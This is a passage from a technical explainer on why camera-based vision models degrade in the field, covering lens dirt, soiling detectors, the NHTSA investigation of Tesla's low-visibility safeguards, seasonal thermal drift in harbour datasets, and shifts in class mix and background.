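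How well repair programs work also depends on the kind of dirt in their training images. NAFNet, one such program, left nearly five times as much squared error in the muddy pictures when it was trained on an older collection of photos taken through dirty phone lenses. Images with synthetic dirt, or with dirt from other cameras, may therefore be poor training for the dirt that collects on a particular camera.

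All the models ran on a powerful desktop graphics card, and several are far too large for a small field device. The results do not show whether compact models lose more accuracy than large ones.

### How quickly a camera gets dirty

Staged dirt shows how severe the loss can be but not how long a camera takes to get that dirty, and a thick splash of wet soil is an extreme case for most cameras. WoodScape, a well-known collection of images from dirty car cameras, has the same limit because its images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, too few to follow dirt as it builds up. Neither collection gives a fouling rate for a roadside, a barn or a riverbed, where spray, dust and algae would build up at different speeds.

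Nobody can work out how often to clean the window without knowing how fast recall falls as it gets dirty. Suppose a slowly building film lowers recall by one point a week and a technician cleans the window every eight weeks. Recall is then 4 points lower on average and 8 points lower just before each visit. Cleaning every two weeks would cut these losses to 1 and 2 points.

Mud splashes follow a different pattern. If they arrive at random, λ times a week on average, and someone cleans the window every T weeks, the window is muddy for this share of the time:

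1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With one splash every ten weeks and a visit every four, the lens is muddy about 18% of the time. With a visit every eight weeks, this rises to 31%. If mud caused a 35-point loss each time, the average loss on the four-week schedule would be about 6 points. The camera would never run at that average level, because at any moment it would be either unaffected or nearly useless. A season average would not show this, and neither would a trial with no splashes.

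Rain complicates both calculations because it can wash dust off the glass or splash mud onto it. An operator can measure how fast dirt builds up at a site by photographing a fixed test card, or a permanent part of the background, at regular intervals and recording the weather and every cleaning.

### How a soiling detector works

Many cameras are too remote for frequent inspection, so engineers use a soiling detector, a second model that estimates where dirt covers the view. Its output can start a washer, alert a technician or make the main system ignore part of the picture.

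*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) describes dirt detectors that differ in how finely they divide the image. SoilingNet, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, assigns one label to each tile of 64 by 64 pixels. A later Valeo detector uses tiles of 4 by 4 pixels. Beránek and colleagues tested networks that label every pixel as one of four classes: clear; transparent, where shapes stay intact but colours may change; semi-transparent, where dirt distorts objects that remain visible; and opaque.

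A coverage estimate is the share of the picture in each class. Suppose a picture of 640 by 640 pixels is divided into 100 of the large tiles, and a drop 40 pixels wide and high falls within one tile, covering 39% of it. If each tile takes the label of most of its pixels, the estimated coverage is zero. If any dirt makes a tile dirty, the estimate is 1%. Pixel labels give the correct figure of 0.39%.

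Even the correct figure can be misleading, because 40 pixels may be enough to hide a distant pedestrian. A stricter limit makes sense for the parts of the picture that matter most. The limit should also depend on the main model, since the detector measures dirt and not the errors that dirt causes. Engineers could place dirty plates in front of the camera, as Park and colleagues did, and find the coverage at which the main model's recall falls by more than the tolerance. Statistical alarms instead respond to unusual inputs or outputs, whatever the cause.

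Soiling detection is probably harder for a fixed camera than for one on a car. As a car moves, the scenery in the image changes while dirt on the lens stays at the same pixels. With a fixed camera, stationary objects such as fences also stay at the same pixels, so movement doesn't distinguish them from a smear.

In the tests by Beránek and colleagues, nine pixel-labelling networks classified between 91.2% and 94.0% of pixels correctly, compared with a published 87.4% for Valeo's detector with small tiles. The comparison is loose because Valeo used all 76,448 images in its collection, of which only 5,000 are public. Network size hardly affected accuracy, which is a more useful result for edge hardware. The smallest version of the best network scored 94.0% and the largest 93.9%.

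### A flawed test of the safeguard

These figures come from the WoodScape dataset, and Beránek and colleagues found two faults in its public part. One was leakage, meaning that information from the test images had got into the training images. Valeo released 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, but divided runs of frames from the same scene and camera between the two folders. Dirt stays in the same place from one frame to the next, so a network could recognise a smear from training and reproduce its outline in the test. A good score would then be weak evidence that the network could handle dirt it had never seen.

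Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They did not report the same networks' scores on the old split, so it is unknown how much the leakage inflates results. The fault in the public folders also does not prove that leakage affected Valeo's earlier results, which used the full collection.

The other fault was in the labels. Checking by hand, the team found 685 images with plainly wrong annotations, such as an outline cut off partway across the picture. Another 519 were ambiguous, mostly between transparent and semi-transparent dirt. About 1,375 were inconsistent, with the same scene labelled differently from one frame to the next. If these groups don't overlap, about half of the public collection has a labelling problem.

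The team then trained networks on progressively cleaner sets. Removing the wrong and ambiguous images made little difference to test accuracy. Also removing the inconsistent ones lowered accuracy for most networks, probably because far fewer images remained. But the test images appear to have kept their original labels, so the experiment cannot show whether cleaner training data produces a better detector. If 5% of the test pixels have the wrong label, a perfect detector scores 95%, and a network that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score higher. One expert did all the cleaning, so the judgements were consistent, but no one else checked them.

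These faults matter more in a safeguard than in an ordinary model, because an operator who trusts a soiling detector may take no warning from it as proof that the main model's outputs are reliable.

### Glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

Sun or fog can blind even a clean camera, so a car that drives by camera needs to recognise those conditions too. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system does so reliably. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

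In mid-2021, Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognize when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024, citing four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

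On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) is the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary stage (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers had also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

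The true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA's opening summary of the engineering analysis (2026) lists six more recent incidents for examination and estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

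Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because the public documents do not show how far those cars drove with FSD on in glare or fog. Human drivers also crash in such conditions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, in particular crashes, a safeguard built for poor visibility gave no warning or warned too late. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the cameras or the model had deteriorated since the cars were new.

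NHTSA's summaries also do not attribute any of the crashes to dirt on a camera. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, such as airborne particles or a light source that prevents it from classifying what is ahead. It notes that wipers can deal with some rain and headlights with darkness. NHTSA also asks in the letter about a December 2024 update that improved camera cleaning, so it has not ruled dirt out as a related matter. A film on the glass could have made glare worse in some of the crashes, but the documents contain no evidence that it did.

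### Tesla's account

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA is concerned that even after the update, the system fails to detect poor visibility or warn properly.

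In April 2025 Tesla said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. In principle, using the sensor's readings before ordinary image processing could preserve detail that the processing discards in very bright areas. It could not recover detail where the sensor had reached its maximum reading or where fog blocked the view. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed its detection-system update or which cars had it.

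Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have been much more confident in public. The July letter quotes a Tesla post that said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post with a video about the system's trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The regulator asked Tesla whether each statement matches what the system can do.

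Most of Tesla's technical case is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the regulator to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate of three crashes in nine.

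The same secrecy covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The regulator considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and has asked for the material behind it. Electrek, which strongly criticizes the removal of radar, infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence. Electrek also reports private messages in which Musk defended relying on cameras. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed when Tesla removed radar and that ordinary radar made the system less safe.

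The July letter, the latest official document found as of December 2026, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. At that point the investigation was open, and the regulator had neither concluded that the cars have a defect nor requested a recall.

### How early a warning has to come

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the driver to stop. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 97 metres to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. In fog that limits the view to 60 metres, the system has to react to the fog itself, because by the time it has trouble with a particular object, the car is already too close to stop.

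The July letter asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control. It also asks for the number of correct and false detections, and how many of the training and test images show fog, glare or airborne dust. These would be sensible measurements for any camera with a degradation alarm, including one mounted on a post.

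How the warning looks and sounds also matters. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The reasons are not public, but the regulator has asked Tesla for them and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor during one minute of driving in 500, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 16% of its alarms would be real. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system, and if the car slows down at each alarm, the false ones create another hazard. A manufacturer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more real cases. The letter asks Tesla to describe every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility,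 and any accompanying increase in missed detections.

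## Light, weather and season

Even a clean camera with an unobstructed view records very different images of the same scene at noon and midnight, or in January and July. Most of these changes recur, so a lower score in one month does not necessarily mean the model has deteriorated.

### How light changes the pixels

A camera adjusts its exposure to keep the average brightness of the picture roughly constant, so how bright an object appears depends on what surrounds it. Suppose the target average is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a dark animal reflects half as much light as the grass behind it, so it appears at about 60. If snow reflects four times as much light as grass, the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter, and the same animal appears at 15. Its outline is clear against the snow, but the markings that distinguish a fox from a dog now span only a few brightness levels.

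At dusk, less light reaches the camera. Photons arrive at random, and a pixel that collects N of them on average has a typical error of √N, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Brightening the image afterwards also brightens the noise, and software that smooths the noise also removes fine detail. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.5 mm during a 1/1000-second exposure and 6 cm during a 1/25-second exposure. Many wildlife cameras switch to an infrared lamp at night, so their night images have no colour.

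Shadows add edges that don't belong to any object. These edges move through the day, and the shadows lengthen towards winter. Low sun reddens a scene, and automatic colour balance only partly corrects this. Leaves hide animals in summer, and bare branches fill the background with thin lines in winter.

Uniform lighting can matter more than bright lighting. *A Smart, Efficient, and Reliable Parking Surveillance System with Edge Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes cameras with small computers that monitored a car park for three months and were correct for 95.6% of the spaces. On the outdoor floor, accuracy was highest under cloud, at 97.5% on weekdays and 99.2% at weekends. It was second highest of the four weather categories in rain, at 93.7% and 96.2%. The team attributed the good results under cloud to consistent lighting across the view. Accuracy was lower in rain than under cloud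 mainly because drops on the lens sometimes hid a space, so part of this apparent weather effect was lens fouling.

One day of recording is enough to cover the change from daylight to darkness. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) used more than 5 million images that 140 cameras took within 24 hours. Seasons take far longer to record, and the scene has to stay the same in the meantime. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, worked around this for drone detection by simulating the same flights, from the same camera positions, with green, yellow and bare trees and in several kinds of weather. They also recorded two real urban views in summer and winter. In existing collections of real drone images, they found that "rain" and "snow" images mostly showed a grey sky or white ground, with little visible rain or snowfall, so a good score on them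 is weak evidence of performance in a blizzard. The simulation in *Beyond Clear Skies* does not include drops on the lens.

### Why thermal cameras drift differently

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature. It works in the dark, which makes it popular for security, but its pictures depend on the weather in a way that ordinary pictures do not. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) explains that the cheaper cameras used in security show each object relative to the coldest and warmest radiation in view and do not measure absolute temperature.

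In a simplified example with invented figures, a thermal camera spreads a winter scene's temperature range of −10°C to 30°C evenly over pixel values from 0 to 255. A person whose clothes are at 20°C appears at 191, and the quay at −2°C appears at 51. On a summer afternoon, the range is 15°C to 55°C, so the person, at 32°C, appears at 108 and paving at 45°C appears at 191. A detector that learned to find people who are brighter than the ground now has to find people who are darker than it. In the evening, the paving cools to 32°C and the person almost disappears, an effect called thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) analyses images with thermal crossover separately from those without it.

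Because the scale is relative, one hot object can also reduce the contrast between others. If a truck with a 90°C engine drives into the winter scene, the camera has to fit a range of 100 degrees into the same 255 values. The difference between the person and the quay shrinks from 140 levels to 56 within moments, although neither has changed temperature.

### One harbour camera and two detectors trained on February

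In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such changes with a single thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They kept two minutes of video from every half hour, 298 hours over eight months, and published it as the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset. They then trained two person detectors, YOLOv5 and the older Faster R-CNN, each on 100 February frames drawn from the coldest day, the week starting that day, or the whole month. They tested the detectors on 100 frames each from January (about as cold as February), April, and August (the warmest month).

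| Detector | 100 training frames from | mAP50, January | mAP50, April | mAP50, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | one day | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| YOLOv5 | one week | 0.794 | 0.454 | 0.486 |
| YOLOv5 | whole month | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN | one day | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Faster R-CNN | one week | 0.674 | 0.279 | 0.306 |
| Faster R-CNN | whole month | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |

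With training frames from the whole month, YOLOv5 scored 31 points lower in April and August than in January, and Faster R-CNN scored 38 points lower in April and 32 lower in August. These drops are too large to be chance. If each test frame were a single yes-or-no answer, a score near 0.5 from 100 frames would have a margin of error of about 10 points either side. This is only a rough guide, because average precision is not a simple count and one frame can contain several people.

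Nikolov and colleagues chose frames that were as far apart as possible in time and temperature. This covers a wide range of conditions with little labelling, but it overrepresents unusually cold or warm moments, so the frames from April may not represent a typical April day.

### August came before February

The obvious reading of the table is that a model trained in February had lost 31 points by August. The dates rule this out. The camera recorded from May to September 2020 and again from January to May 2021. The August images are therefore six months older than the February images that trained the detectors, and the January images are older too. Only the April images came later. (The challenge paper by Johansen and colleagues gives the coldest day as 13 February 2020, but its recordings begin on 14 May 2020, so the year must be 2021.)

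The study thus measures how well a detector trained in one season performs in another. This is useful to know before installing a camera in February, but it doesn't establish a rate of decline, and dividing 31 points by six months would not give a valid one.

Nikolov and colleagues also conclude that training frames from a week or month made all the models better and more stable than frames from a single day. But both detectors scored highest in all three test months when their 100 training frames came from one day. The differences are mostly a few points, too small to be reliable with 100 test frames, so these results support neither approach. The conclusion fits the study's two autoencoders better. These networks compress an image and rebuild it, and their error rises when the image is unfamiliar. With 5,000 training frames from the whole month instead of one day, the simpler autoencoder's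 error on April frames fell by almost half.

### Temperature and humidity explain only part of it

Nikolov and colleagues correlated weather measurements with each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For YOLOv5, the correlation was 0.26 with both temperature and humidity. For Faster R-CNN, it was 0.35 with temperature and 0.46 with humidity. All the published correlations are positive, even though the detectors did worse in warmer months, so the table probably omits the signs. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship with temperature or humidity alone accounts for between 7% and 21% of the variation in F1 score. Wind speed and rainfall had no significant linear relationship with either detector's score.

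The paper goes further and describes a causal relationship, based on a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series, such as temperature, help to predict another. The test can't rule out a third factor that drives both. The team ran three versions of the test, and only one showed that temperature helped to predict YOLOv5's score. None showed this for Faster R-CNN.

Temperature also doesn't easily explain the April result. April averaged 4.5°C, only 5 degrees warmer than February, but YOLOv5 did as badly as it did in August, which averaged 16.9°C. April was very humid, at 97%, but detectors in the later challenge did better in humid air. Something else about April must have mattered, perhaps the rain, the people on the quay or the choice of 100 frames.

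### The alarm on 5 March

Nikolov and colleagues also tested a way to decide when to collect new training data. They took four values for the February images: temperature, humidity, whether it was day or night, and the simpler autoencoder's error. Two standard programs for finding outliers learned the normal range of these values and then checked the recordings from all the other days. The first seven-day run with many outliers began on 5 March. The team added 100 frames from the following week to the 100 from February and retrained the detectors.

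| Detector | Training frames | mAP50, January | mAP50, April | mAP50, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | February 100 | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | February 100, March 100 | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | February 100 | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN | February 100, March 100 | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

The new frames helped in every month, but they also doubled the training set. YOLOv5 gained 8 points in January, when the weather was no closer to March than to February, so some of the benefit probably came from having more data. Its larger gain of 18 points in April suggests that the March frames also added information missing from the February frames. Training on 200 February frames would have shown how much of the gain came from the amount of data and how much from the new conditions. A second comparison, with 100 frames from a randomly chosen week, would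 have shown whether the alarm came at a good time to collect new frames.

Three of the alarm's four inputs describe the weather or the time of day, so it can go off because March is warmer than February, even if the detector is still as accurate as before. The study reports no detector scores for March, but the later challenge reports them for a larger set of images from the same camera. Its standard YOLOv5 model, trained on February, scored 0.307 in January, 0.285 in March and 0.204 in April, so it had lost only 2 points when the alarm would have sounded. An operator could call this a useful early warning or a false alarm, depending on how large a drop they can tolerate, and one alarm in one year can't show which is more common.

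### The 2022 challenge, month by month

For their 2022 challenge, Johansen and colleagues extended the labels to 1,689 clips from 188 days and to four classes: people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Entrants trained on one day, one week or one month of February and submitted predictions for eight other months. The organisers scored each month separately with mAP50:95, which gives lower figures than mAP50. They ranked teams by an average that gave more weight to months further from February.

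Their results table runs from January to September, which looks like time passing after the training data. Here are the scores in the order in which the camera recorded the images, with average temperatures from the 2021 study:

| Month recorded | Average temperature | Winner, trained on one day | Winner, trained on one month | Baseline, trained on one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 10.7°C | 0.267 | 0.303 | 0.156 |
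| June 2020 | 16.4°C | 0.275 | 0.293 | 0.154 |
| July 2020 | 12.9°C | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.144 |
| August 2020 | 16.9°C | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.194 |
| September 2020 | – | 0.296 | 0.478 | 0.183 |
| January 2021 | −0.5°C | 0.305 | 0.414 | 0.307 |
| March 2021 | 3.8°C | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.285 |
| April 2021 | 4.5°C | 0.307 | 0.341 | 0.204 |

Scores did not fall steadily over time or as temperatures rose. The winning detector trained on one day of data scored 0.305 in January, 0.231 in July and 0.296 in September. July was its worst month although June and August were both warmer, so temperature alone doesn't explain the differences between months. Its best month was April, which was very difficult in the 2021 study.

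The September scores should be interpreted with caution. With more training data, the winner's score rose from 0.296 to 0.478 and the runner-up's from 0.142 to 0.474, far more than in any other month. One possible reason is that mAP gives each class equal weight. According to ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, motorcycles make up about 32,000 of the 6.9 million labelled boxes, less than half a percent, but count for a quarter of the score. Detecting or missing a few motorcycles can therefore change a month's score substantially. For an operator who mostly cares about people, the monthly score for people alone is more useful.

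Better methods made the scores more even across months. With one day of training data, the baseline's score in its worst month was 28% of its score in its best month, compared with 75% for the winner. The winning team started from a pre-trained detector, varied its training images artificially, combined several trained models, and linked boxes across neighbouring frames to strengthen weak detections. The results don't show how much each step contributed. Entrants submitted predictions rather than programs that had to run on a small device, so the winning method may be too slow for edge hardware.

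Increasing the training data from one day to one month raised the winner's score in every test month, but it also widened the gap between its best and worst months from 8 points to 22. Judging the two versions only by consistency would therefore favor the one that scored lower in every test month. The score in the worst month, which rose from 0.231 to 0.257, is a better guide for an operator who depends on the camera in July.

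### LTDv2 and the 2026 challenge

*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to this dataset, which has more than a million frames, almost 7 million labels and detailed weather records. These totals match the data from the 2022 challenge so closely that LTDv2 probably contains the same recordings. It is far larger than the 100-frame test sets of 2021, so its results are much less likely to be due to chance. But if the recordings are the same, they end on 30 April 2021, two weeks short of a full year. No calendar month would then appear twice, so the data couldn't separate the effects of season from a lasting decline in performance.

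A challenge in late 2025 used LTDv2 to score detectors on overall mAP and on how consistent they stayed over time. The results appeared at WACV, a computer-vision conference, in March 2026. Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* that 60 people registered and 14 teams reached the final phase. They found that even newer detectors still had failures that depended on the month. The main errors were badly placed boxes and wrong classes.

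*Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection* (Zaben and Islam, 2026) gives monthly figures for one such detector, YOLOv11m. Training programs usually vary the colours of images at random so that a model learns to ignore them, but greyscale thermal images have no colour to vary. Zaben and Islam switched off these colour changes and kept random changes in brightness. Their weighted score was 0.448, compared with 0.429 for the official baseline. Overall mAP50 was 0.505, with a peak of 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April. The change adds no computation when the detector runs, which makes it attractive for edge hardware, but the 2-point gain in weighted score is small beside the 17-point difference in mAP50 between February and April. The published figures don't show whether that difference was wider before the change.

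In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) trained several networks, each on images of similar appearance, and a small program that sends each new image to the most suitable ones, using as few as possible to save computation. They report the highest peak accuracy and a more consistent ranking from month to month. However, a detector can consistently rank above other detectors and still score much lower in one month than in another. All the networks must also fit in the device's memory, even if only one or two run at a time.

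### A year of pictures from the seabed

Thermal results don't transfer directly to ordinary cameras, because warm paving doesn't turn people from bright to dark in visible light. *Assessing the Image Concept Drift at the OBSEA Coastal Underwater Cabled Observatory* (2022) provides a year of data from a fixed colour camera, though one 20 metres underwater off the Catalan coast, facing an artificial reef 3.5 metres away. The camera took a picture every half hour throughout 2014, using lamps at night, and an operator labelled the fish in all 14,025 images.

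The team trained a ResNet18 classifier in two ways. They first split the whole year's fish at random, half for training and half for testing, and the classifier was right 93.7% of the time. They then used a chronological split to imitate a real deployment, training on 30% of the fish from January to April and testing on the rest of the data month by month. Accuracy fell to 72.6% overall and declined as the year went on. A separate fish detector, trained the same way, also got worse.

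The 21-point difference between the two results is a reason to distrust random splits. A random split lets a model train on every season in which it will be tested, but a newly installed camera has no images from the months ahead. Part of the difference may also come from the amount of training data. The first experiment used about 14,300 fish, and the second used about 1,900 if the 30% refers to the fish seen in those four months. Training on 1,900 fish drawn from the whole year would have shown how much of the difference came from the smaller set.

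The monthly decline has several possible causes. Algae grew on the window, the water was sometimes cloudy, and the mix of species changed. Saddled seabream made up 62% of the labelled fish from January to April but only 7% in September, when two-banded seabream made up 59%. Three classes with fewer than ten fish each in the first four months became more common later, but they account for less than 5% of the test fish, so they can't explain most of the decline.

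The measured accuracy probably overstates the classifier's performance throughout, because the test excluded fish whose species the operator could not identify, more than half of the 62,000. If cloudy water or algae made more fish unrecognisable in some months, the test excluded more of the hardest cases from those months.

Saddled seabream were back in December, at 43% of the fish, and data from that month could have shown whether performance recovered as winter returned. But on 11 December the team replaced the camera with a different model that had a much higher resolution. The study therefore documents a decline over one year at one site, but not how much of it would have reversed.

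### Difficult months and unfamiliar months

A model may score poorly in April because that month's images differ from its training images, or because they are difficult for any model. New training images help in the first case, while the second may need a lamp, another sensor or a lower accuracy target.

Training a separate model for each month and testing every model on every month can help separate the effect of an unfamiliar season from that of difficult images. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) reports this comparison for satellite images, which only loosely resemble those from a fixed camera. For 10 of the 12 months, the model trained on the same month did best, so familiarity mattered. But the December model reached an overlap score of only 0.17 even on December images, while models trained on February or March typically scored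 between 0.32 and 0.41 on images from February to October. December images were apparently poor for both training and testing, and matching the season could not fix that.

Nikolov and colleagues did not train a detector on April images, so their results can't show whether the April images of the harbour were difficult in themselves or just unfamiliar to the detectors. Anyone could now test this with the labels available in LTDv2.

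Conditions can differ from one winter to the next. *Integrated monitoring of ice in selected Swiss lakes* (2020) used fixed webcams to estimate how much of a lake had frozen. It trained models on the winter of 2016–17 and tested them on the following one. Models trained on both winters reproduced the true ice cover more reliably from day to day. Images from one winter did not cover the full range of how ice, snow and open water can look from the same camera, so a lower score a year later doesn't by itself prove that the camera or the model has deteriorated.

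## Changes in what appears before the camera, and updating the model

The underwater camera off the Catalan coast recorded mostly saddled seabream in early 2014 and mostly two-banded seabream that September. A change like this can lower a model's accuracy even when the light is good and the lens is clean. Retraining the model on recent images is the obvious remedy, but it sometimes makes the model worse, and it makes decline harder to measure.

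### The same model with a different class mix

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of deer and 60% of foxes. When deer make up 90% of the animals that pass the camera, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

When deer make up only half, it is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

Overall accuracy has fallen by 14 points, although the model recognises each species just as well as before. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies for each class, is 77.5% in both periods. Balanced accuracy is the better measure of whether the model has changed, while overall accuracy is the share of the camera's answers that are right.

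With labels from both periods, an operator can separate the two effects. If accuracy on deer has also fallen to 92%, the later overall figure is 76%. Weighting the later accuracies by the original 90/10 mix gives 88.8%, so of the 15.5 points lost, 2.7 come from poorer recognition of deer and 12.8 from the new mix. Weighting by the later mix instead attributes 1.5 points to recognition and 14 to the mix, so anyone publishing such a split should state which mix they used.

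*DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap this wide between classes for a frozen model tested on objects cropped from driving video. The model was right on 98.4% of cars but only 53.8% of trucks, and it labelled 41% of the trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was still 88.8%, because cars and people made up most of the objects. If trucks replaced cars in a tenth of all crops, perhaps because a road opened to freight, overall accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points.

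### Moved rocks, knocked cameras and new species

Backgrounds change too. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues, 2020) describes cameras in Texas that watched small watering fountains, where the task was to separate images with animals from empty ones. Existing models, trained on other wildlife collections, reported an animal in nearly every empty image. When the researchers digitally removed the fountain, the models began to classify those images correctly.

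The team then trained their own models, one for day and one for night. To see how well such models last, they trained a version on images from July 2017 and tested it on images from 2019:

| Model | Measure | Original test | 2019 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Animals found | 87% | 81.4% |
| Day | Empty images recognised as empty | 96% | 77.7% |
| Night | Animals found | 99% | 94.8% |
| Night | Empty images recognised as empty | 96% | 95.8% |

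The paper gives the fall in accuracy on empty daytime images as 19.8 points, slightly more than the 18.3 in the table. Either figure means far more false alarms. If 7% of daytime images contain an animal, as in the team's labelled collection, precision drops from about 62% to 22%.

In daytime images, plants had grown and objects such as rocks and buckets had moved. At night, the infrared flash washes out most of the background, and the night model's false alarms hardly increased over the same two years. This supports the team's view that background changes caused most of the daytime loss. But the cameras record in May, June and July, and backgrounds differed more between months than within a month, so part of the loss may come from testing a model trained on July images on images from May and June.

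Moallem and colleagues also built a program to detect when the model needs retraining. It averages a day's images from one site, which removes animals and moving shadows, and compares the result with similar averages from the training data. For each comparison, it computes the similarity in 25 overlapping windows and takes the standard deviation of the 25 values. If the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 for every background in the training data, the program issues a retraining alert. It did so for a day in July 2019 when the old model found only 67% of the animals and recognised 60% of the empty images. A retrained model scored 100% on both measures, but the team had retrained it with images from that same day, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would perform on later days.

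The alarm also misses changes that lower the similarity equally in every window. A moved rock lowers the similarity in only a few windows, which raises the standard deviation. But if someone knocks the camera and similarity drops to 0.4 in all 25 windows, the standard deviation is zero and the alarm does not go off.

Retraining the model cannot fix every problem caused by knocking the camera. Turning the camera by 3 degrees shifts the scene by roughly 96 pixels in an image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. The detector may still find every animal, but a counting line fixed in the image will cross a different part of the ground.

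A new species also causes errors, because a classifier with no label for it misidentifies every animal of that species. If the new species makes up 8% of the animals and the model is right on 90% of the others, overall accuracy falls to 82.8%. Balanced accuracy also falls if the test includes the new species, but doesn't change if the test covers only the original species.

### A Manhattan intersection in 2019/2020 and 2023

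An older study of a single road camera is easy to misread as evidence of decline. Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Constellation Dataset*, used a camera high on a building above a Manhattan intersection. They trained one detector on images from 2019 and 2020 and another on images from 2023, then tested both on each period:

| Training images | Test images | Pedestrians (AP) | Vehicles (AP) | mAP |
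|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/2020 | 2019/2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| 2019/2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| 2023 | 2019/2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 78.5 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 92.8 |

The older detector lost only 1.1 points between the two periods, getting worse on vehicles and slightly better on pedestrians. On the 2023 images, it scored 7.2 points lower than the detector trained on them. Turkcan and colleagues describe the result as performance drift and recommend regular updates. The 7.2-point gap is a reason to update, but it doesn't measure how much the older detector declined.

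The newer detector may have done better partly because it trained on more varied scenes. The older training set has 6,160 frames recorded at 10 per second, so it covers only about ten minutes of video. The newer one has 4,070 frames taken 20 seconds apart, which covers about 23 hours. Training the newer detector on ten minutes of video from 2023 would have made the comparison fairer. The test sets may also differ in difficulty. If pedestrians were easier to detect in the 2023 images, this could have hidden some real decline in the older detector.

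### StreamTrap and its 546 wildlife cameras

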